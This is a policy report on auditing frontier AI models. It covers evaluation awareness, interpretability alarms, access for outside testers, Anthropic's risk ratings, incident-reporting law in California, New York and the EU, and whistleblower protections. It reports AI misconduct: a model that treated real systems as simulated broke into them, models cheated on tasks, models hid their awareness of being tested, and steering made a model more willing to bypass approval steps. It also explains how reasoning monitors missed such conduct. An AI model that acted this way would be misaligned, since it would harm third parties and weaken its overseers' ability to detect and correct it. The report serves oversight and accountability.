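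Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems. It had realistic data for situations inside the company, which were among the most worrying, and earlier models had behaved in real use much as it expected. It also suggested, more speculatively, that a real emergency might look so strange that the model would suspect it was a test. If so, the model's behavior in suspicious-looking tests would be a fair guide to how it would act in a real emergency.

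Anthropic's other reason was that steering against evaluation awareness changed behavior only modestly. The most effective steering direction made the model more willing to bypass approval steps and to accept claims of authorization it could not check. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic took this as a sign that evaluation awareness may do more to help the model act on its concerns than to help it notice them. This suggests that some of the model's caution might disappear outside a test.

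The size of the effect cannot be compared with April's, because Anthropic steered Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength it had used on Mythos Preview to avoid degrading the output. A modest change at that strength does not show that the newer model's behavior depended less on test awareness.

### Later models

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most alignment measures. The improvement is hard to separate from the increased suspicion, because a model may score better when it suspects a test. Testers can at least compare transcripts in which the model states this suspicion with those in which it doesn't.

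By November, Anthropic was scoring white-box findings for Mythos 5.2 partly on whether the internal state affected what the model did. This is more useful than collecting striking examples, but it means a reading that hasn't been reproduced tends to score low. The hypothetical "concealment" alarms would probably score low too, because nobody has linked them to anything the candidate left out of a review.

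These documents don't establish a trend in unstated awareness. The 29% figure came from one token per turn, while the Mythos 5 study sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and used a different measure. A higher number from the second method could result from a more thorough search.

### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating in August

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The August Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic later said it raised the rating because it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations were disclosed.

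By Mowshowitz's account of the report, Anthropic's separate claims about its models still implied a very low risk, and it chose the higher rating out of caution. Internal readings are not part of this explanation. Mowshowitz agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify the higher rating even if every claim was right.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three break-ins by Claude models during exercises that wrongly had internet access. It initially accepted the models' written statements that they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that conclusion, at least for the worst case, and said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements.

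Most of the evidence for the new view came from behavior. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual tool results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely than the original run to recognize a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Interpretability evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than it was. Internal evidence thus played the supporting role that Greenblatt expected.

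Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An activation monitor would not depend on the model's own account in the same way. But the internal evidence was weak even in hindsight, so it gives little reason to think such a monitor would have caught the attack.

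The incident also shows that a model can do real damage when it treats a real situation as a test.

Anthropic responded to the visible conduct by isolating its test environments more strictly, expanding its monitoring and adding a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents of similar severity beyond a fourth that Anthropic had already identified. The search looked for signs of internet access, so it would not find a model that had only considered doing harm.

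### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

None of the examples from OpenAI and Google DeepMind shows what either company would do if an internal audit raised a concern that behavioral tests failed to reproduce. OpenAI's activation classifiers can lead staff to stop a research job, but investigators look for bad conduct first. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team starts from a suspicious action that someone has already seen.

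Anthropic kept its Model 2 inside the company, but it told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release, so this isn't a precedent either. The hypothetical product team can point out that these cases offer no precedent for its restrictions, but it can't conclude that no developer has ever imposed such restrictions, because a developer could hold a model back over an internal reading without saying so publicly.

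## What can external testers see, and what happens to their findings?

Suppose the developer asks an outside tester for a second opinion on the 21 unexplained alarms before the hypothetical code reviewer launches with the committee's restrictions. That opinion is useful only if the developer lets the tester repeat the readings, and outside testers seldom get that much access. Most work from a model's outputs, often with its written reasoning. There seems to be no public example of an outside group running a white-box audit of a frontier model before its release. Private testers also can't stop a release, although some governments can.

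### What each kind of access can answer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time testers have. It describes three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, testers query the model and see its outputs and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access includes full activations and the ability to fine-tune the model.

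Applied to an internal alarm, which is an inference from these categories, the differences look like this:

| What the tester gets | What it can find out | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Whether the flagged problem appears on the inputs it tries | Whether the model recognized the tests |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model mentions a test, or a plan to leave something out | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
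| Activations or weights | Whether the reading recurs, how often the detector fires on honest text, and whether steering changes behavior | What in training caused the reading |
| Documents and staff | How auditors set the threshold, what training rewarded, and which alarms the developer dismissed | Whether the developer's answers are accurate |

Testers can learn more from a model's written reasoning if they can edit it as well as read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

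A model's written reasoning still leaves a lot out. According to figures Apollo cites from Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, someone who could read only the model's text would have missed about eight in nine cases of evaluation awareness.

Apollo therefore wants outside testers to have access to activations, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and any steering tools the company uses to suppress evaluation awareness. More generally, it wants outsiders to get the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that an alternative works equally well. Equal access makes sense for an internal alarm because nobody can judge a detector without running it.

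Access of this kind could settle the earlier disagreement about how often the hypothetical audit flags sound models, which the auditors put at 5% and a skeptical executive at 45%. The test would need, for example, 20 models that both sides accept as sound, and finding them would be the main difficulty. Suppose the developer supplied them and the tester's repeat of the audit flagged one. If the executive were right, the audit would flag one or none about once in 9,000 tries. If the auditors were right, it would do so about 74% of the time.

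Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since even the probabilities a model returns can help someone work out its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce this risk by offering some internal tools through an interface, without handing over the weights. The hypothetical developer could run the "concealment" detector on its own servers and return a score for any text the tester submits.

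Charnock and colleagues suggest giving external testers white-box access and comprehensive information when a model's capabilities jump sharply, or when a deployment decision depends on the evaluation. The second condition would cover the hypothetical tester. Charnock and colleagues class this level of access as "more innovative" than current practice.

### What testers had in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, has published the most about its access. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and got OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

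OpenAI gave METR similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. For this model, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

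METR found the visible misconduct partly reassuring, since a company that catches and reports cheating would probably catch worse. It said it could worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide it. METR thinks testers can't determine before release whether such a model is evading detection unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems. The same question applies to the hypothetical candidate, which passed its tests but set off unexplained alarms.

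Apollo also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them and not said so. Its activations could help show which happened.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading systems before and after deployment, and the UK government says companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute has white-box experience from its sandbagging game, but its own red team prepared the models for that exercise. In October 2026, it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, but this was an investigation after the incident rather than a pre-launch check.

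Much less is public about the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with developers on testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions work with CAISI but does not describe the access CAISI had. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with UK AISI before the model's release in 2024.

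The published findings from white-box audits of frontier models before release therefore seem to come from the developers. An outside group could have run such an audit and been barred by confidentiality terms from saying so. But Apollo, which says it has worked with all the frontier labs on pre-deployment testing, was still asking for access to activations in May 2026.

### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

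A tester can learn a good deal from documents and staff without access to the model's activations. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its general reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and probably had no consistent dangerous goals.

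METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from the alignment assessment, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including the assumption that training had not penalized the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. METR's list of evidence does not include activations.

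The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing the model. The hypothetical tester could similarly ask whether training rewarded short code reviews.

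METR agreed that the risk was very low but raised three significant objections:

- Opus 4 might engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote down, perhaps because training had taught it not to.
- Evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed, since a model could learn to recognize tests without reasoning about them in words.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

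METR could leave the first two objections unresolved partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, but that justification is weaker for the models of 2026. Both objections concern what happens inside a model, so white-box access might have let METR investigate them instead of only raising them.

METR had to rely on some evidence it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To catch any misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is a weak check against deliberate deception, though nothing suggests that Anthropic misled METR.

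An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, and Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points by then. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that more discussion and time could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements. They also say the exercise led to changes in training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

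METR did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

### External review under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, requires external review only when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. The trust can also request, in public or in private, a review of any report. An unexplained alarm in a less capable model would lead to a review only if the trust heard about it and asked for one.

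Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, including how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so a group whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies' continued business is unsuitable. Neither the reviewing organizations nor the people involved can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't have close personal ties to anyone there.

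Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, and it expects to spend some time answering questions. The policy does not guarantee access to the model, its activations or the flagged transcripts, so reviewers might have to judge Anthropic's argument about an alarm without checking the alarm themselves.

External reviewers can't block anything. They get the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, after the executives have made their decision, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the full review ahead of the board's, which would at least let the directors read the criticism before they act.

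Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They must also say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements, so the public can learn whether the missing evidence matters without seeing it.

An external review may come too late to affect a launch. METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on October 20, at least seven weeks after the report. The review could influence Anthropic's next decision, but not one already made in August.

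### Secrecy, time and money

OpenAI's contracts are stricter about publication. The excerpts it has released require testers to submit their work for written approval, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers discover by using them. Once a model is public, a tester can often reproduce a behavioral finding on the public version and publish the result. This is harder with an internal finding, because ordinary customers can't read a proprietary model's activations.

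When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review changed no conclusions. Still, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR got better terms for a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But they could redact their own non-public information, and they could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

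METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. An internal alarm that no one has reproduced could easily fall short of being solidly defensible.

Secrecy also makes it harder for testers to compare findings. METR (2026) restricts its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. During the pilot review, it talked to Apollo about an early version of Opus 4 only with permission.

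Testers often have less time before a launch than in the pilot review. Charnock and colleagues, who consider access windows ranging to more than 20 business days, report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the hypothetical tester could run and check 500 realistic reviews a day and found no failures in five days, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.12%, at 95% confidence. After twenty days without a failure, that upper limit would fall to 0.03%. A longer window also gives testers time to debug their tools and design tests for the particular alarm, which probably matters more here.

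Investigations after an incident can be rushed too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should include running the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

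OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but a tester may still want the next contract. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. METR has been open about protecting its relationships with developers, which suggests that testers who refuse payment still face pressure, because they need to be invited back.

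### When the tester and the developer disagree

Suppose the tester spends ten working days with the detector and concludes that nobody has explained the 21 alarms, while the product team insists they are false. The tester has a few options, and its contract determines how many it can use.

An external tester can report privately, including transcripts and readings that it could never publish. METR's questions to Anthropic show that private reporting can change a developer's position, but it works badly if the report goes only to people who already reject the finding. The tester should agree at the start that its report will go to the board committee, which should answer in writing by a set date. This recommendation is an inference, not an established practice.

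A tester can also refuse to endorse the developer's conclusion, roughly as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo as saying it found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but that the model so often said it was being tested that more such testing would reveal little about its alignment. Apollo thought substantial further experiments would be necessary, but Anthropic still released the model.

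A tester's refusal reveals no trade secrets, and a developer can hardly dispute how confident the tester says it is. But the public may misread the refusal. A hurried reader could take Apollo's statement as a pass, since Apollo began by reporting no egregious problem.

A published dissent is harder to misread. Anthropic's policy would let reviewers publish one as long as they protected confidential details, whereas a tester under OpenAI's standard terms would need approval. METR partly solves this by attaching a short statement to some reports that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. If a developer redacted an important internal reading and barred any mention of the redaction, METR could withhold the statement, and regular readers would notice.

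Telling a government is the most serious step. The contract excerpts from OpenAI let a tester disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure, but they contain no general exception for voluntary warnings. A tester that voluntarily went to a regulator might therefore breach its contract, unless the law protected it.

A government tester avoids part of this problem because officials already have the finding, but it may still need the developer's goodwill to get access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that British testing before deployment is voluntary, though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out legislation. While testing remains voluntary, a company that dislikes the institute's conclusions could offer less access next time.

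In the hypothetical case, the tester responds to the alarms by reporting privately to the board committee and declining to endorse the claim that the candidate does not conceal problems. That is probably enough, because the candidate can't merge code and someone repeats its reviews. Public dissent or a warning to a government would be easier to justify if the developer lifted those restrictions without answering the report. After the tester reports, the product team drafts a sentence for the launch documents saying that external testing found no concealment. The sentence is accurate about the candidate's behavior, but it omits the tester's main conclusion.

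## What must be written down, and who must be told?

A good record would let people inside the hypothetical company correct the product team's statement that external testing found no concealment. It would also let a second team check whether the board committee was right to allow the launch.

California, New York and the EU require some parts of a record of this kind, but not all of it. They would also rarely require a developer to tell a regulator about an alarm that testers couldn't reproduce.

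### A record that a second team can check

People who took no part in the decision should be able to repeat the readings, recompute the estimate and see the reasons for any disagreement. The table shows a short record for the hypothetical case. Items marked "Advisable" are sensible, but no published rule clearly requires them.

| Item | Hypothetical entry | Who requires it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model snapshot | The saved release candidate that produced the readings, and the version that shipped | Advisable |
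| Detector and threshold | "Concealment" feature, 99th percentile of the saved calibration set | Advisable |
| Raw readings | 30 of 1,000 reviews passed the threshold; 21 remain after the auditors set aside nine about masked passwords, against an expected four | Advisable |
| Rival explanations | Faulty detector, harmless subject matter, missed inputs, test recognition, or a state with no effect, with the evidence on each | Advisable |
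| Reproduction attempts | No serious omission in 4,000 sessions or 3,000 replays; one-sentence reviews omitted flaws in 9 of 200 runs, against 8 of 200 for the previous release | EU law, for adversarial testing |
| Restrictions | No permission to merge code, and a second review of all code | Anthropic's policy, for models in its Risk Reports |
| Dissent | The product team wanted no restrictions; the tester would not endorse the claim that the model doesn't conceal problems | Anthropic's policy, for internal feedback on Risk Reports |
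| Decision | The board committee allowed the launch with both restrictions, on an estimated 3.5% to 13% chance of a flaw | OpenAI's framework |
| What would reopen it | A serious omission in real use, more alarms in a new version, or a request for permission to merge | OpenAI's framework |

The company rules in the last column differ in legal force. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Its promise to document why a risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning might fail, therefore has legal force. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles the California requirements in separate documents, so a breach of the policy would not automatically break state law.

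The auditors should record their failed attempts as well as their successes, including how many features they watched, which searches they abandoned and how often testers rewrote their prompts. Without this information, a second team can't judge how easily the alarm could have arisen by chance.

The record should also list the base rate, error rates and catch rate behind the estimate. If a second team measured a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%, it could then change that one figure, and the hypothetical estimate of 13% would fall to 6.8%.

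Developers should keep the raw material as well as the summaries. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) shows why, although the failure it describes did not involve an internal alarm. For eleven months, the classifiers meant to block dangerous biological requests did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic.

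Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts and not just the flags. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff read the 62 that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also revised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

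### Does internal evidence improve an audit report?

A record full of internal readings can look more rigorous than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether such readings improve written audits, though the audits were of policy documents rather than AI models. In each of 60 cases, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, read a passage from a law or other governance text and wrote a report on the duties and exceptions in it. The model had to cite evidence for its findings.

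Yoo produced 600 reports under ten conditions, changing only the extra evidence and keeping the passage, instructions and report writer the same. Some reports had "surface" evidence, meaning sentences picked out of the passage. Others had readings from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, including labeled sparse autoencoder features and the results of steering. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied the internal readings from a different case.

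Five reviewers took part in the checking, which covered 240 reports from the four main conditions. These are the average scores from 1 to 5, where a high score is good except for misuse:

| Extra evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
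| Internal, from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were worse than the surface reports. They were less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases and contained more misuse of evidence in all 60. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but misuse still rose in every case. The combined package averaged about 23 items, compared with about three in the surface package, so the gain might have come from its size or variety.

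The misuse score of 5.00 in the last row is unsurprising, because every internal reading the writer could cite there was irrelevant. It is more worrying that 39 of those 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The writer could get the policy right by reading the passage, then cite readings from somewhere else as evidence. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem either, since reports cited about ten items on average whether or not they had the right internal readings.

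The writer also tended to cite evidence that was easy to read. With the correct internal package, it cited 93% of the available feature labels but only 3% of the steering results, although steering is better suited to testing cause and effect. In a separate check, Yoo copied activations from runs on intact questions into runs on altered ones to see where this restored the right answer. It did so at two layers for questions about how strong an obligation was, though the effect vanished when Yoo reworded the prompt, and at no layer for questions about who held authority. The feature labels suggested a much broader influence than these results did.

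Despite these results, internal readings may still be useful in investigating an alarm. The meaning of a policy passage doesn't depend on what happens inside Gemma, but the hypothetical auditors are asking about the model that produced their readings. Yoo also used one small model as the writer and did not test whether human auditors would be fooled.

The swapped-evidence condition is still worth copying. The hypothetical developer could give a second writer the readings from 21 ordinary reviews and present them as the alarms. If that writer reached the same conclusion with the same confidence, the original report's conclusion probably didn't depend on the readings it cited.

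### When must a developer report a finding?

In this hypothetical, the developer and its model are large enough for the rules in all three places to apply. In California and New York, the rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

**European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

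Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. That harm can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The 21 hypothetical alarms involve no such harm or breach.

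Audit flags are the sort of thing the European Commission wants providers to keep a record of. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's view that early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost, so providers should document them before anything goes wrong. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that this principle has not yet been proven in practice. The Commission has issued a template for the reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

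**California.** State law comes closer to covering an internal alarm. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require death, injury or other harm. In the fourth, a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

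The developer almost certainly has nothing to report. The hypothetical alarms came from real code reviews, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. But an active feature is not a deceptive technique that the model has used, and nobody has found a review that hid anything serious. A 3.5% to 13% chance of concealment in code reviews also falls well short of demonstrating an increased risk of catastrophe.

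Even reproducing the problem might not change that. If testers had provoked the candidate into hiding a serious flaw, the definition would exclude the incident because it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. But the developer would have a strong reason to go back to the real reviews, where a hidden flaw could count.

**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same way. The governor signed the amended law on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the reporting period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The hypothetical auditors suspect that the model might conceal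 problems but don't yet have grounds to believe that it has deceived the company, so the alarms would probably not start the reporting period.

| Place | Deadline for a reportable incident | Does an unreproduced alarm count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, under the code | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
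| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |

The states' different deadlines would matter if the facts changed. Suppose that on a Monday in February 2027 an engineer finds that one of the 21 reviews left out a hole in the company's own monitoring software, and the transcript shows that the model had noticed it. If the company's lawyers thought this met the definition, New York would require a report by Thursday, probably before anyone knew the cause. California would give the company until the Tuesday two weeks later. Both states let developers amend a report as they learn more.

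A regulator can also learn of an alarm indirectly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the hypothetical developer's assessment discussed the 21 alarms, the summary could mention them, but the law doesn't require the summary to list individual pieces of evidence. New York will have a similar rule, except that its regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

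Members of the public can report a suspected critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

A company can also treat an alarm as an incident internally even if no law requires the company to report it. OpenAI's incident response plan, for example, uses broader definitions than the reporting laws do, and staff decide separately whether they must tell an authority.

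### What can a developer leave out in public?

With each new frontier model, large developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They don't have to publish what the evaluators concluded. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) sets out the same redaction rule for New York.

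Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. In California, the penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

This rule may not cover the hypothetical product team's sentence, because a claim about code reviews may not count as a claim about catastrophic risk. The sentence would mislead customers even if the rule doesn't apply. In the hypothetical case, the lead auditor adds that the tester did not endorse the conclusion and that some internal readings remain unexplained. The board committee approves the longer version.

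Anthropic promises to disclose whenever it redacts part of a public Risk Report, and it aims to briefly explain why. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much.

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the instance called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

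The review also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Because of the redaction, outsiders can't tell whether the incident involved an internal reading, visible misconduct or both. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction.

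The Claude model that reviewed this report about Claude models was not independent, as it acknowledged at the start of its review, and it spent only 24 minutes on the task. But it could compare the draft with internal records that most outsiders never see. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating, and records should preserve that sort of dissent.

The abstract version it suggests would work well for many internal alarms. The hypothetical developer could state that a feature associated with concealment was active in 21 code reviews, that testers could not reproduce a problem, and that the model is therefore not allowed to merge code. This would reveal nothing about the model's design or the customers' code.

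### What can staff do if they disagree?

An employee who thinks the company is ignoring a warning can start by reporting it internally. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also be an option.

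Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee who made the report from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those the investigation did not support, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

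This route is weak because it covers only breaches of the policy. The policy has no rule on alarms that have not been reproduced, so an executive could dismiss one without breaching anything. The auditor would then be disputing the executive's judgment, and the reporting process isn't designed to settle such disputes.

California law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the hypothetical lead auditor. A developer may not stop these employees from giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of this law. This protection does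 not cover telling a journalist.

If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the developer to stop the punishment while the case continues.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The employee who makes the report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally. This channel is probably the better legal route for an alarm that has not been reproduced, although the concern must still involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

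New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there would have to rely on more general laws.

A developer could strengthen its auditors' position by putting its rule for unexplained alarms in the framework it publishes under California law. The rule could, for example, withhold risky permissions from a model until a named person has answered the auditors in writing. If an executive then ignored the rule, a large developer could face a penalty, and an auditor could report the breach without proving that the model was dangerous. This is an inference from how the law's provisions fit together, and no court is known to have tested it. The risk of penalties might also lead developers to write vaguer rules or to weaken them later, which California allows if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.
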